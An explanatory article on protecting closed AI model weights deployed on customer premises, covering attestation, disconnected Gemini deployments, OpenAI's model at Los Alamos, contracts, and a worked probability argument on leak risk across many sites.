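Companies that place closed models on customers' premises don't rely on encryption alone. When Claude runs in a customer's data centre, the customer's employees may work in the same building as the weights, but AWS still operates the servers. This is much like an ordinary cloud service, except that AWS doesn't control who enters the building.

Google Distributed Cloud runs Gemini on customers' premises, and the customer can own the machines, so confidential computing matters more. In the version with no outside connection, the server can't contact Google for a key each time it starts. A system on the site has to check the attestation report and release the key, so that system needs protection too.

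With a disconnected copy, the developer also loses most of the control it has over a model on its own servers. Google could not withdraw the model, as Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, without the customer's cooperation. A key that expires after a few months would limit the problem, but the customer could lose the model if a renewal failed.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, where OpenAI couldn't supervise the model from its own offices.

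OpenAI didn't explain publicly how it would protect the weights there. The laboratory already has guards, staff with security clearances and networks built to keep nuclear secrets, and leaking classified information is a serious crime. These measures may protect the weights from outsiders and disloyal employees better than most companies could, but OpenAI still has to trust the government that runs the laboratory.

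With private customers, a contract can provide some protection for the weights. It can forbid the customer to open the machines, allow inspections and require the customer to return the hardware when the agreement ends. The threat of a lawsuit is a good deterrent for a bank with a reputation and assets to lose. But a lawsuit can't undo a leak, and a developer may struggle to prove which customer was responsible unless each copy has its own watermark.

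### Which customers this suits

The number of customers matters as much as their honesty, because one leak is enough. If each site independently has a probability p of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n sites is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 carefully chosen customers and a 0.1% yearly risk of theft at each, the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one is about 2% a year. With a million phones and a risk of only 0.001% each, it is more than 99.99%. These risks are invented for illustration, and phones wouldn't be independent. A method that worked on one would probably work on others of the same model, which makes mass distribution look even worse.

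Protected copies on site therefore suit a few large organisations that can't send their data elsewhere, have enough work to keep the machines busy and would lose a lot by breaking the contract. Banks and hospital groups are good examples. These organisations must also accept sealed equipment and outside inspections in their own buildings, which some will dislike.

Governments have some of the strongest reasons to want a model on site, but a capable state would also have the resources to take the hardware apart, and a foreign company would have little chance of stopping it in court. A developer would be wise to supply only governments it would trust with the weights themselves.

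A customer can distil the model without ever seeing its weights, and the developer is less likely to notice this on a disconnected machine than through an API. For people at home, the realistic choices remain an open-weight model, a small closed model whose weights the developer could lose without serious harm, or a connection to somebody else's server.
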